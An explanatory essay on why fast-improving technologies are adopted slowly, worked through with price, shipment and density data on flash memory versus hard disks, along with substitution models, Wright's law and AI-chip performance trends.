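# Fast-improving technology and slow adoption: storage, energy, infrastructure and the forecasting of AI-driven change

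## What is being compared: improvement, sales and stock in use

Flash memory is a type of chip that keeps its contents when the power goes off. Fujio Masuoka, an engineer at Toshiba, announced it at a conference in December 1984, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Flash memory released (Toshiba)*. Early flash cost 10,000 to 100,000 times as much as hard-disk storage, according to *Technology Development History* by KIOXIA, Toshiba's former memory business. By 2025 it cost between four and five times as much, based on average prices in *Data Storage Trends*, by Lauhoff and Shahidi (2026) of IBM. Flash is also faster than disk and has no moving parts to break.

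Hard disks still hold most of the data in large data centres, mainly because they cost less per byte. Two Google engineers, Greenfield and Pollen (2025), wrote in *Colossus under the hood* that no storage designer would now specify a system built only from disks, but that Google keeps "the bulk of the data" on them. Meta (2026) rebuilt its storage for AI training so that memory and flash hold the working copies, while the permanent store remains on disk.

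How fast a technology improves and how fast people and firms change what they own and do are separate quantities. Someone who followed only the price of flash might have expected it to replace disks long ago, and Kioxia's engineers did work from the idea that it eventually would. Someone could also miss flash's takeover of notebook computers by looking only at data centres. Solar panels, factory motors and AI models raise the same difficulty. Forecasters of AI-driven change often need to predict adoption but have good data only on improvement.

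### Exponential growth and doubling times

An improvement curve is the path over time of a technology's performance or unit price, whether or not anyone has adopted it. Many such curves are roughly exponential, which means that the quantity changes by about the same percentage each year. If something grows at a yearly rate $g$, then after $t$ years it has multiplied by $(1+g)^t$, and the time it needs to double is

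$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}.$$

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing, estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025. Putting $g = 0.49$ into the formula gives 0.693 / 0.399, or 1.7 years, which is the doubling time in Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*. Dividing 100 by 49 gives about two years, which is too long because each year's gain builds on the last. The same formula works for falling prices with a minus sign, so a price that drops 17% a year halves in about 3.7 years.

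Epoch's 90% confidence interval for the growth rate is 36% to 66% a year, so the doubling time could be from 1.4 to 2.3 years. Growth was also uneven. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A trend line fitted in mid-2024 would have given a much lower growth rate.

### Two kinds of S-curve

No exponential growth lasts forever, so people usually picture growth as an S-curve that rises slowly at first, then steeply, then flattens. They use the term "S-curve" for two different graphs, which are easy to confuse.

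The innovation S-curve plots performance against time. *Could cloud storage be disrupted in the next decade?* (Chatzieleftheriou, Stefanovici and colleagues, 2020) divides it into three stages. In the era of ferment, engineers do not yet understand the basic mechanism well, and progress is slow. During take-off, they can scale it up by a steady rule of thumb. At maturity, the old methods of improvement run out. The paper uses the curve only as a qualitative guide, which seems wise, since nobody can be sure where the top is until progress has slowed.

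The adoption S-curve plots the share of a market, or of a population, that has the technology. Its simplest mathematical form is the logistic curve. If $s$ is the share of the new technology, then the ratio of new to old, $s/(1-s)$, grows exponentially. This gives a handy way to think about takeover time, the years a technology needs to go from 10% to 90% of a market. At 10% the ratio is 1 to 9 and at 90% it is 9 to 1, so it has to grow 81-fold, which takes about 6.3 doublings. If the ratio doubles every two years, the takeover time is nearly 13 years. The climb from 0.1% to 10% takes slightly longer than that, at the same rate of growth, and for most of it hardly anyone outside the industry would notice. (Real markets needn't follow the logistic, and many technologies level off well short of 100%.)

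A technology can stop improving quickly and keep its market, at least for a while. Chatzieleftheriou and colleagues judged in 2020 that disk technology had reached maturity and that the time was right for something to disrupt at least one of the established storage media. But David Rosenthal noted in *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) that disk's share of the bytes shipped each year rose in 2024 after a long decline.

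### Moore's law as an improvement curve

The most famous improvement curve is Moore's law, usually stated as the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years. It does not describe how fast computer speed, computer prices or the number of computer owners change.

Gordon Moore, then head of research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, based the original version of his law on the cost of each component on a chip. Adding components makes each one cheaper at first, since they share the same piece of silicon and the same package, but past some point defects ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises again. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) estimated that this cost was lowest at about 50 components per chip, observed that the number had been doubling yearly, and projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. The trend line rested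 on five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. Cost determined which chips Moore counted, but he estimated the fall in cost separately, expecting a component in 1970 to cost a tenth as much to make as in 1965.

Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke this growth down by source. By the annual doubling law, complexity should have risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, a combined factor of about 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from better circuit and device designs that wasted less of the chip's surface. That last source was nearly exhausted, because the components in the newest memory chips were already packed almost as closely as possible. Moore expected at most another factor of four from it, and therefore expected the doubling time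 to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. Smooth exponential growth can thus be the product of several unrelated kinds of progress, and it slows when one of them runs out.

For a few decades the transistor count was also a fair stand-in for speed, because smaller transistors could switch faster without producing more heat per unit of area. This regularity, known as Dennard scaling, ended around 2005, although transistor counts kept rising.

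The industry's own measure has also become less accurate. Chipmakers name each manufacturing generation, or "node", after a length in nanometres, but *The Node Is Nonsense* points out that most of the critical features of a 7-nanometre transistor are considerably larger than 7 nanometres. The mismatch goes back about two decades. In 2020 a group of engineers proposed replacing the node name with the densities of logic transistors, memory cells, and the connections between processor and main memory. For the leading technology of the time, these were 38 million, 383 million and 12 thousand per square millimetre, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Experts invent a new way to track semiconductor technology*.

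People who study AI hardware mostly measure what chips do rather than their transistors. Robi Rahman of Epoch AI found that arithmetic speed in a common number format grew 36% a year (*The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*) and that energy efficiency grew 40% a year (*Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*). Performance per dollar, as noted above, grew 49% a year. These figures cover different chips and periods, so the gaps between them may not mean much, but a claim about how fast chips improve is incomplete unless it names the metric.

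The 49% is also not quite a pure improvement curve. Epoch weights each chip by what buyers spent on it, so the number moves when buyers switch chips as well as when engineers design better ones. Google's TPU v6e delivered about two and a half times as much per dollar as the average chip bought at the end of 2025. (Part of that advantage is an artefact, since Epoch prices Google's chips near what Google pays to have them made, and Nvidia's at what customers pay.)

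### Four dates in the life of a technology

Between an idea that works and a world that runs on it there are at least four dates worth keeping apart:

- the laboratory demonstration;
- the first product on sale;
- the year in which the new technology makes up half of what people buy;
- the year in which it makes up half of what people have in use.

Sales and stock in use differ because old purchases stay in service. A technology's sales share is its share of what people buy in a given year. Its stock share is its share of everything in use, including equipment bought long ago. If owners replace a tenth of their machines each year, a sales share of 50% adds at most five percentage points to the stock share in a year.

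Epoch's chip data show the gap between share of sales and share of stock in a market that moves about as fast as any. Blackwell chips passed half of quarterly spending in the second quarter of 2025 and reached 79% by the fourth. But they made up only about 39% of all spending from the start of 2023, when the data begin, to the end of 2025. Cumulative spending is a rough proxy for the stock, since it leaves out earlier purchases and doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired. Epoch also warns that it counts chips sold, some of which were not yet running. The stock lags much further behind sales in markets where total sales are flat, because rapid growth like this keeps the stock young.

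How long flash memory took to be adopted depends on which start and end points are chosen. Intel sold its first flash chip in 1988, according to Tom's Hardware's *Flash Memory Turns 25 Years Old*, four years after Masuoka's 1984 announcement. NAND flash, the denser variety that suits mass storage, went on sale in 1991, seven years after the announcement. Samsung introduced the first high-volume Windows XP notebook with a flash drive in 2006, 22 years after the announcement and 15 years after the first NAND product. More than four decades after the announcement, flash still does not hold half of the data in large data centres. The start date is also open to dispute, since the Computer History Museum's *1991* dates the invention to 1980.

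All of these are correct, so a writer can make adoption look fast or slow by choosing among them. An adoption lag is the time from invention or first sale to some level of use, and it is meaningful only if the writer specifies the starting point, the level of use and the market. Flash, for example, has a single laboratory date, but its later history in notebooks was quite different from its history in data centres.

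### Displacement, addition and intensity of use

A new technology can gain share while use of the old one falls, which is displacement, or while use of both grows, which is addition. Disks lost share to flash over the 2010s, but the quantity of disk storage shipped, in bits, still grew about 12% a year between 2012 and 2025 on Lauhoff and Shahidi's figures, so by that measure flash was an addition. The number of drives sold can fall even as bits shipped grow, because each drive holds far more than it used to. Chatzieleftheriou and colleagues cited a forecast that unit sales in 2022 would be half their peak. The right measure depends on the question, since a disk factory's employees might care about drives and an archivist about bits.

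A forecast can be wrong if it treats the growth of a new technology as the end of an old one. When total demand rises quickly, the new technology can account for most of the growth without reducing use of the old one.

Having access to a technology is different from intensity of use, meaning how often and for how much of the work an adopter uses it. If every new storage system in Google's data centres includes some flash, a survey of whether flash is used would show 100% adoption, even if most bytes were on disks. But the share of bytes on flash can understate how much it is used. Greenfield and Pollen explain that Google's software tries to predict which files applications will soon need and puts those on flash, so when the predictions are right, flash handles most of the reads while holding a small portion of the data. Similarly, if a firm has bought an AI subscription for all its staff,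 a yes-or-no question about adoption would not show how often they use it or for how much of their work.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

No single record covers improvement, sales, stock and use together. Equipment lifetimes can be used to calculate how fast a stock turns over if owners replace things only when they wear out, but not to predict whether owners will scrap them early. Shipment and price records are fairly precise about what firms sold, but the stock has to be inferred from them. The development history of a single product shows what took up the time between a working prototype and volume production, but only for that industry. Energy history and cross-country adoption data cover many technologies over long periods, which is the best check against picking a convenient example, but the data sets often differ in when they say a technology started and what level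 they count as adoption. Construction records give dates for power lines, substations and other physical structures, which helps to show how quickly the supporting equipment can grow. Surveys and usage logs cover AI. Surveys can include people who don't use it at all, but depend on what respondents remember and how they interpret the question. Logs record actual use in detail, but usually only for one company's customers.

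## Why replacement takes years even when the new technology improves fast

A new technology can improve every year and still take decades to replace an old one, even if buyers are fully informed and choose sensibly. The old technology usually gets cheaper too, and the equipment people already own may last for decades. Sales shift from old to new gradually, and manufacturers have to build enough factories to supply the whole market. A simple formula for each of these delays gives a rough estimate of its size, but leaves a lot out. Numbers without a source are worked examples, not measurements.

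### The old technology gets cheaper too

Suppose the new technology costs $R$ times as much as the old one, and that the two prices fall each year by the fractions $d_{new}$ and $d_{old}$. They meet after

$$t = \frac{\ln R}{\ln\left(\dfrac{1-d_{old}}{1-d_{new}}\right)}$$

years. The wait depends on how far apart the two rates are, so a rapid fall in the new technology's price doesn't help much if the old one's is falling nearly as fast.

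Lauhoff and Shahidi put the average 2025 price (revenue divided by bits shipped) at about $66 per terabyte for flash and $15 for disk, with average yearly falls since 2012 of 17% and 13%. $R$ is therefore 4.4, and at those rates flash would match disk's price in about 31 years (ln(4.4)/ln(0.87/0.83)). Lauhoff and Shahidi don't make this forecast, and it would be a poor one because it assumes three more decades of steady progress in both technologies, which would bring the price of each down to about 19 cents per terabyte. But in this calculation, most of the wait comes from disk's own progress. If disk stayed at $15, flash would match it in about eight years. At its usual rate, though, disk would fall to about $5 in that time.

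An error of a couple of percentage points in either rate can also change the forecast by decades. If flash prices fell 20% a year instead of 17%, the wait would be 18 years. At 15% it would be 64 years, and at 13% the two prices would never meet.

When a new technology threatens an old one, the makers of the old one sometimes improve it faster, which management scholars call the sailing ship effect. Dattee, FitzPatrick and Weil use a simulation in *The dynamics of technological substitutions* to show how this defensive surge can delay a substitution. Disk makers improved their drives quickly without needing such a threat. According to Chatzieleftheriou and colleagues, they doubled drive capacity about every two years from 1995 to 2005, mostly by packing bits more densely. When that slowed, they put more platters (the spinning discs that hold the data) into each drive, then filled drives with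 helium so that the platters could be thinner, then overlapped the data tracks to gain another 20% in capacity.

Adner and Kapoor (2011) argue in *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution* that whether a replacement is quick or takes decades depends on the obstacles the new technology still faces, including those in the products and suppliers around it, and on how much the old technology can still improve. Replacement should be quickest when the obstacles are few and the old technology has little room to improve, and slowest when the obstacles are many and it has a lot of room. The published version of the paper draws its evidence from ten changes of technology in lithography equipment, the machines that print circuits onto chips.

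Buyers can switch before prices are equal, however. If a terabyte of flash is worth $v$ times as much to a buyer as a terabyte of disk, then $R/v$ replaces $R$ in the formula. A buyer who would pay double should switch in about 17 years, and one who would pay 4.4 times as much should have switched in 2025. Every doubling of $v$ shortens the wait by nearly 15 years.

Big disks are slow for their size, which raises $v$. A standard drive can read from only one platter at a time, so extra platters add capacity without adding reads per second. Cloud companies therefore tend to use only part of a large drive for data that customers read often, and fill the rest with data that customers rarely read. If half of the drive were usable for frequently read data and the other half were worth nothing, disk would cost $30 per useful terabyte, and flash would be only 2.2 times as expensive. In 2019, manufacturers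 introduced drives with two independent arms, which roughly double the rate of reads, but Chatzieleftheriou and colleagues considered this "a losing battle" while capacities kept growing.

The size of the purchase also matters. At 2025 average prices, half a terabyte of flash for a laptop costs about $25 more than half a terabyte of disk, and many people would pay that for a faster and sturdier machine. (The real difference is probably smaller, since even a tiny disk drive needs a motor and an arm.) For a company storing a million terabytes, the difference is $51 million.

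### Old equipment stays in use

Even after every buyer has switched, the old equipment keeps running. Suppose that each piece of equipment lasts exactly $L$ years and that purchases grow at a constant rate $g$. The stock then consists of everything that people bought in the last $L$ years, and the share that they bought in the last $t$ years is

$$\frac{1-e^{-gt}}{1-e^{-gL}}.$$

With no growth, this is $t/L$. Suppose equipment lasts 40 years and all sales switch to the new type on a single day.

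| Yearly growth in purchases | Years until half of the stock is new | Old equipment still running at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 50% |
| 3% | 14 | 77% |
| 10% | 7 | 98% |

Market growth quickly raises the new type's share of the stock, but it doesn't cause owners to retire old equipment. At each date, a growing market has more equipment of the old type left than a flat one, because owners bought most of it recently and it will last many more years. At 10% annual growth, half of the stock is of the new type within seven years, even though almost none of the old equipment has been replaced.

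Equipment wears out at different ages, so Dattee and colleagues assume that owners replace a fixed fraction of their equipment each year, equal to one divided by its average life. If that life is 40 years, owners replace a fortieth of the remaining old stock each year. Half of the old stock is gone after 28 years, and 37% is still there after 40. If every unit lasted exactly 40 years and ages were evenly spread, half would be gone after 20 years.

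Slower improvement in a technology can also slow its replacement, because owners keep equipment longer. In 2020 Chatzieleftheriou and colleagues noted that cloud companies were trying to keep servers for five years, say, instead of three, because chips were no longer improving enough to justify such frequent upgrades. But if the number of servers stays constant, that change only lengthens the time needed to replace half of them from a year and a half to two and a half years. Turnover is a much smaller obstacle for servers than for buildings or power stations.

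*An age structured demographic theory of technological change* (2013) contrasts economists' "vintage" models, in which each generation of equipment has an optimal lifetime, with a large empirical literature in technology forecasting that describes substitution as a gradual S-curve. The S-curve drops the unrealistic assumption that all buyers switch at the same time.

### How sales shift from old to new

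The standard version comes from Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*. They assumed that a new technology gains market share at a rate proportional to the share it has, multiplied by the share it has yet to win. This gives the logistic curve,

$$\frac{f}{1-f}=e^{b(t-t_0)},$$

where $f$ is the new technology's share, $t_0$ is the year in which it reaches half of the market, and $b$ sets the pace. The takeover time, from 10% to 90%, is $\ln(81)/b$, or about $4.4/b$.

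Fisher and Pry fitted the curve to 17 substitutions, and Peterka and Fleck (1978), in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, reproduce the full list. The takeover times run from about 8 years to 58, with a median of 26. These are some of them:

| Substitution | Takeover time (years) | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic for natural rubber | 58 | 1956 |
| Margarine for butter | 56 | 1957 |
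| Water-based for oil-based house paint | 43 | 1967 |
| Open-hearth for Bessemer steel | 42 | 1907 |
| Plastic for hardwood floors in homes | 25 | 1966 |
| Plastic for other pleasure-boat hulls | 20 | 1966 |
| Basic-oxygen for open-hearth steel | 10.5 | 1968 |
| Detergent for soap (US) | 8.75 | 1951 |

Detergent replaced soap quickly, probably in part because a household uses up its soap in weeks and can then buy something else. But the type of product doesn't by itself determine how long replacement takes, since one change of steelmaking process took 42 years and the next took about ten.

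Market shares fit the curve well, and much more closely than total output fit any simple pattern. The main outliers came from synthetic rubber during the Second World War, when a large effort to support it pushed it ahead of the trend. Peterka and Fleck also report that Cesare Marchetti, a physicist who extended the model to energy, used data from before 1940 to reproduce oil's share of US energy up to 1970 to within one percent. Marchetti was working with a known outcome, though, which is an easier test than a real forecast.

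A good fit doesn't explain why $b$ is large in one case and small in another. Peterka and Fleck offer a derivation from the economics of investment. Suppose that producers pay for new capacity out of their profits and sell at the same price $p$. If a unit of output costs $c$ to make, and adding one unit of yearly output takes an investment of $k$, then output grows at the rate $(p-c)/k$. Subtracting the old technology's growth rate from the new one's removes the price, which leaves

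$$b=\frac{c_{old}-c_{new}}{k}.$$

If a new process saves $10 a tonne and a plant costs $100 for each tonne of yearly output, $b$ is 0.1 and the takeover time is 44 years. If it saves $40 a tonne, the takeover time is 11 years. A process with a real advantage can therefore take decades to spread through an industry whose plants are expensive. The paper cites earlier work by the economist Edwin Mansfield, which also found that industries adopted more profitable technologies faster and those that needed a relatively large investment more slowly.

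Spinrad (1980), in *Market Substitution Models and Economic Parameters*, objected that the derivation's pricing assumptions come from centrally planned economies and don't apply in market ones. The simple version also leaves out investors who will fund a business through years of losses, although Peterka and Fleck themselves say that no technology can start from zero without outside money. With enough outside money, a new technology can grow much faster than its profits would allow.

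A more basic limitation is that the Fisher–Pry curve assumes the substitution has really begun and will run to completion. A technology that reached 2% of its market and then failed has no takeover time, so it can't appear in the list. Even a substitution past its midpoint can reverse, as margarine's did. Fisher and Pry's curve had margarine rising from 10% of the market in 1929 to 90% in 1985 and about 98% in 2005. The curve held up well at first. Its midpoint was 1957, and *Butter and Margarine Availability Over the Last Century* (Bentley and Ash, 2016) records that margarine passed butter in the United States in 1958. But margarine peaked in 1976 at 12 pounds per person a year, which was roughly 70% of the two spreads together if butter was still near its 1972 level of 5 pounds. By 2005 Americans were again eating more butter than margarine, even though butter cost $3.28 a pound and margarine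 89 cents.

Health advice seems to have been part of the cause. Sellers had promoted margarine as lower in saturated fat, but then people began to worry about its trans fats. Cooking and salad oils were also taking customers from both products, so the combined supply of butter and margarine fell by nearly half over 25 years. Dattee and colleagues criticise the model for excluding any third competitor, fixing the pace of substitution once it has begun, and ignoring changes in price and performance. They also point out that sales of an old product can collapse suddenly when its successor takes off, as happened with video cassettes and generations of memory chips. The curve can therefore overestimate or underestimate the speed of replacement.

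When it does hold, the stock still changes later than sales. If total sales are constant and equipment lasts a fixed $L$ years, the new technology reaches half of the stock exactly $L/2$ years after it reaches half of sales. This lag is the same whatever the takeover time, because the logistic curve is symmetrical about its midpoint. Suppose the takeover time for sales is 20 years and the equipment lasts 40. The new technology's share of sales takes ten years to rise from 10% to 50%, and its share of the stock takes another 20 to reach 50%, for a total of 30 years.

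### Costs fall as production grows

So far the improvement curve has been something that happens by itself. Often it depends on how much of the product people make. In 1936 Theodore Wright described a regular relationship between the cost of making an aeroplane and the number already made, which researchers now call Wright's law. The standard form, as *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) sets it out, makes unit cost a power law in cumulative production,

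$$c=c_0\left(\frac{z}{z_0}\right)^{-\alpha},$$

where $z$ is the total number of units ever made, and $c_0$ and $z_0$ are the present cost and total. The learning rate is the percentage fall in unit cost for each doubling of that total, and equals $1-2^{-\alpha}$. If the learning rate is 20%, cutting the cost in half takes about three doublings, or nearly nine times as much cumulative production. Cutting it to a tenth takes more than ten doublings, or about 1,300 times as much. With a learning rate of 10%, even halving the cost takes 96 times as much.

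Wright's law has no term for time. If it describes the real cause, cost won't fall until somebody builds factories and runs them, however many years pass. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) points out that if cumulative production grows exponentially, Wright's law and an exponential fall in cost over time can both be true, so the effect of production can look like steady progress over time. With a learning rate of 20% and cumulative production growing 50% a year, cost falls about 12% a year. If that growth slows to 10% a year, cost falls about 3% a year. Someone who extends the earlier cost trend is therefore assuming, perhaps without noticing, that production will keep growing at the earlier rate.

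It is hard to tell from past data whether costs fall because production grows or because time passes. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on production (Wright's law) with forecasts based on a steady yearly trend, for products ranging from milk to neoprene rubber. The errors of the two methods were highly correlated, even though the Wright's-law forecasts used production figures from the period being forecast. A real forecaster doesn't have those figures and would have to predict production first, which is close to predicting adoption. Falling costs could also cause production to grow, since people buy more of something when it gets cheaper.

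Wright's law gives a newcomer a big advantage because costs fall with each doubling of total production, and a newcomer can double its total sooner. An industry that has made a million units needs to make only another million, compared with another billion for an industry that has made a billion. An old industry whose sales are shrinking can also become less efficient. Chatzieleftheriou and colleagues expected disk makers to spread their fixed costs over fewer drives, raising the cost of each one. Replacement may therefore speed up once it gets going.

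Even with unlimited demand, manufacturers still have to build the capacity to meet it. Suppose a new product makes up 1% of its market's output, every customer already wants it, and its makers can double their capacity every two years. They will need 13 years to supply the whole market at its present size. If the market grows 10% a year, they will need about 18 years. The calculation has the same form as the one for prices, because the level the new product has to reach is again changing.

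### Why owners keep equipment that nobody would buy

Somebody who needs a machine compares the full cost of the old type with the full cost of the new. But an owner whose machine still works has already paid for it and can recover only its resale value, if any, so the owner compares the cost of running it with the full cost of a new one.

Suppose an old type of machine costs $1,000, lasts ten years and needs $100 a year for power and repairs. Ignoring interest, its full cost is $200 a year. A new type costs $700, also lasts ten years, and needs $50 a year to run, for a full cost of $120 a year. Anyone buying a machine would save money by choosing the new type, but anyone who already has a working old one would save money by keeping it, because keeping it costs $100 a year and replacing it costs $120. The new type can therefore reach a 100% share of sales while all the working old machines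 stay in use.

Peterka and Fleck build a similar limit into their model. They assume that an old technology's output shrinks no faster than its equipment wears out, and that its owners save money by not replacing that equipment. Such an industry can keep selling for a long time at prices too low to cover the cost of a new plant.

Rapid improvement can make owners wait even longer. Suppose that the new machine's price drops to $400, so that its full cost is $90 a year. Replacing the old machine now would save $10 over the next year. But if the price is still falling 10% a year, waiting one year takes $40 off the purchase, so the sensible choice is to wait. In some markets, then, a steep improvement curve is itself a reason for people to put off buying. (A business that is losing customers to better-equipped rivals can't afford to be so patient.)

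Owners can sometimes gain by scrapping a working machine. If it takes up floor space or a power connection that a much better machine could use, the extra output the better machine would have produced is part of the cost of keeping the old one. Where space or power is very scarce, owners may replace equipment long before it wears out.

### What would shorten the delays

The price gap closes soonest if the old technology stops improving. With the storage figures, that alone would cut the wait from 31 years to eight, a larger reduction than any plausible acceleration in flash would bring. If the old technology keeps improving, finding customers who value something it can't do helps. Dattee and colleagues include such niches in their simulation, where a crude and expensive technology can spread before it can compete on price in the main market. If Wright's law holds, those early sales also make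 the product cheaper for everyone else.

Stock turnover is faster where equipment is short-lived or where owners have a reason to scrap it early, such as expensive fuel, a subsidy or a ban. Turnover matters less when an improvement can be added to equipment people already have. A software update can change what millions of machines do within days, without anyone buying new hardware. The 40-year example therefore fits software poorly, although software still runs on physical computers, and a firm may need to invest in training or new procedures before it gains much from an update.

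Outside money can speed up the shift in sales, because producers no longer have to fund growth from their own profits. The wartime effort behind synthetic rubber shows that a determined push can move a market well off its usual adoption curve, at least for a time. A big customer can also speed up production. Chatzieleftheriou and colleagues argue that a large cloud company could launch a new storage medium through its own orders alone. They estimate that an exabyte (a million terabytes) fills about 100 racks with some 60,000 disks, and that an order of this size would bring costs down. A company with hundreds of data centres could easily place such an order. Makers can also save years by converting existing factories instead of building new ones.

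Removing one delay doesn't remove the others, and speeding up one step of a long process saves time only in proportion to how long that step took. If flash became as cheap as disk tomorrow, flash makers would still need the capacity to replace disks, and data centres would still have working drives that cost little to keep. Some of the four delays can overlap, since companies can build factories while old equipment wears out, so adding them up would overstate the total wait.

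## Flash memory and hard disks: what shipment and price records show

Analysts have tracked prices and shipments of flash and disk for long enough to compare calculations of how one technology replaces another with what happened in a real market. Flash replaced disks in laptops. In bulk storage, the price gap between the two narrowed for years but began to widen again after 2023, and a shortage in 2026 made it very wide.

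### How each medium stores a bit

A hard disk stores data in a thin film of magnetic grains on a spinning platter. A head at the end of a moving arm writes a bit by magnetising a small patch of grains in one of two directions, and reads it by sensing the direction. Flash stores data as electric charge. Each cell in a flash chip is a transistor with an insulated layer that traps electrons, and the trapped charge changes the voltage needed to switch the transistor on. A chip that distinguishes eight levels of charge stores three bits per cell, and one that distinguishes sixteen stores four. These are called triple-level cell (TLC) and quad-level cell (QLC) flash. QLC is cheaper per bit than TLC, but slower and less durable.

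Flash is faster than disk mainly because it has no moving parts. A disk drive has to swing its arm to the right track and then wait for the right part of the platter to come round. Platters in data-centre drives typically turn 7,200 times a minute, so half a turn alone takes about four milliseconds. A flash chip selects its cells electrically, usually in less than a tenth of a millisecond, and a solid-state drive (SSD) can read from many chips at once. The difference is smaller for long, continuous reads, when the arm hardly moves.

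Disks are cheaper than flash because they are simpler to make, even though flash packs bits more tightly. IBM's *Future of Archival Storage* (2024) gives the size of a bit on a 2022 disk as about 44 by 13 nanometres. A bit of flash takes up the equivalent of 17 by 17 nanometres, about half the area, because chipmakers stack the cells in layers. But a flash factory has to build every cell, and each extra layer means more processing, while a disk factory only has to coat a platter with an even film. The disk's head creates the bits later, when it writes.

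### Laptops and data centres

The first flash-based solid-state drive appeared in 1991. Flash became the normal choice in new laptops over roughly the 15 years after Samsung's 2006 notebook. A 2005 *Scientific American* article predicted that small hard drives would soon replace flash in phones, cameras and household appliances. The Register's *Kryder's law craps out* points out that the reverse happened.

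The price per byte matters much more in data centres, and disk makers came to depend on them. In *Talk at Seagate* (DSHR's Blog, 2016), David Rosenthal expected cloud storage to be the only large growing market for disks by 2020. He quoted a forecast from Nidec, which makes most disk-drive motors, that drive sales would fall from about 400 million in 2016 to 333 million in 2020. By late 2026 Seagate, one of the two largest disk makers, got about 80% of its revenue from data centres and shipped them about 90% of its capacity, according to its finance chief, Gianluca Romano, in MarketBeat's *Seagate Technology Sees Widening Storage Gap, Plans Bigger Buybacks*. Most of that capacity is in nearline drives, the high-capacity disks that data centres use for bulk storage.

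### IBM's yearly figures

IBM researchers present the most useful public series at the Library of Congress, which holds regular meetings on storing digital collections. These are the figures that Lauhoff and Shahidi gave in March 2026:

| | Flash | Disk | Tape cartridges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipped in 2025 (exabytes) | about 1,000 | about 1,645 | 177 (2024) |
| Yearly growth in shipments since 2012 | 32% | 12% | 11% (to 2024) |
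| Price per terabyte in 2025 | $66–70 | $15 | $2 |
| Yearly change in price since 2012 | −17% | −13% | −14% |
| Areal density in 2025 (gigabits per square inch) | about 18,600 | about 2,130 | 20 |
| Yearly growth in areal density since 2012 | 31% | 8.5% | 19% |

Areal density is the number of bits stored per square inch, and the table gives the highest density of any product on sale. The flash and disk prices are revenue divided by bits shipped, so they are averages rather than the prices of particular products. The flash figures cover all flash chips, including those in phones and memory cards. The tape price is for the cheapest cartridge on one website and excludes the drives and robots needed to use it. The tape shipments and price both assume that the data can be compressed.

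SSDs account for less than half of the flash shipped. On DSHR's Blog (2025), Rosenthal noted that in the previous year's edition they amounted to only about 30% of disk's bits. Lauhoff (2025) put 2024 shipments at 1,230 exabytes of disk and 867 of flash. SSDs therefore came to about 370 exabytes, many of which went into laptops.

Multiplying prices by quantities gives 2025 revenues of about $66 billion for the flash industry and about $25 billion for the disk industry. Flash had overtaken disk in revenue but was still well behind in bits shipped.

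For most of the period, flash had been gaining on disk in bits shipped. But between 2024 and 2025, disk shipments grew 34% and flash shipments only 15%, which raised disk's share of the combined total from 59% to 62%. Disk's growth that year is uncertain because the 2024 total, 1,230 exabytes, is the same as the one Lauhoff and Decad (2024) had listed for 2023, which looks like a mistake in one edition. DSHR's Blog dates the turning point to 2024.

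Flash prices also moved a lot from year to year. The average rose from $50 a terabyte in 2023, when disk cost $16, to $75 in 2024. A few such years can change the apparent long-run trend. The 2023 edition put the average yearly price fall since 2012 at 22% for flash and 17% for disk, while the 2025 edition put them at 17% and 13%. Calculating the years to price parity from the 2023 figures would have given 18 instead of 31.

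The number of bits per square inch of flash grew 31% a year, while the price per bit fell 17% a year. If the price per square inch had stayed the same, the price per bit would have fallen 24% a year. The price per square inch therefore seems to have risen by about 9% a year, probably because of the extra layers. This inference is rough, since the densities are for the best products and the prices are averages, but it suggests that density is a poor guide to price.

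### The slowdown in disk prices

The Kryder rate is the yearly percentage fall in the price of a unit of disk storage. It is named after Mark Kryder, a former chief technology officer of Seagate. A 2005 *Scientific American* article reported that areal density had risen about 50-million-fold since the first disk drive in 1956, which works out to a doubling about every 1.9 years. Prices fell 30–40% a year for three decades. In a 2017 post on DSHR's Blog, Rosenthal recalled that in early 2011 people widely believed such rates were "a law of nature".

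This belief mattered to libraries and archives, because it meant that anyone who could afford to store data for a few years could afford to store it forever. Suppose that an archive replaces its disks every five years and that prices fall by a fraction $k$ each year. Ignoring interest and running costs, the total it will ever spend on disks for a fixed collection is

$$\frac{1}{1-(1-k)^5}$$

times its first purchase. With $k$ at 35%, all later purchases together add only 13% to the first one. At 13% they double the bill, and at 5% the total is more than four times the first purchase.

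Then the fall in prices slowed. Preeti Gupta of the University of California, Santa Cruz, reviewed the price data in 2014, and she and Rosenthal found that the slowdown had begun in 2010. That was before the floods in Thailand in October 2011, which destroyed 40% of the world's disk manufacturing capacity and made prices jump. By 2014 a gigabyte of disk cost more than seven times what it would have if prices had kept falling at the earlier rate of 35–40% a year. Four years with no fall at all would have produced a gap of about six to eight times, so prices had hardly fallen since 2010.

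The most likely underlying cause is physical. Storing more bits in the same area requires smaller magnetic grains, but very small grains can flip by themselves when they are warm. A material that holds its magnetisation more firmly solves this, but writing to it requires a stronger field, and according to IBM's slides, disk makers have run out of known materials for producing one. Disk makers eventually got around the problem by heating the spot they write to, but that took many years. Tape bits are about 90 times the area of disk bits, so tape can use much larger grains and has more room to improve.

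Forecasters who assumed that the trend would continue were badly wrong. In 2009 Kryder wrote that a 2.5-inch drive with two platters would hold more than 40 terabytes by 2020. When The Register checked in 2014, platters of that size held 500 to 667 gigabytes, so density would have had to rise about 40-fold in six years to meet his forecast. Seagate started shipping a 40-terabyte drive in 2026, but it uses ten platters of 4 terabytes each.

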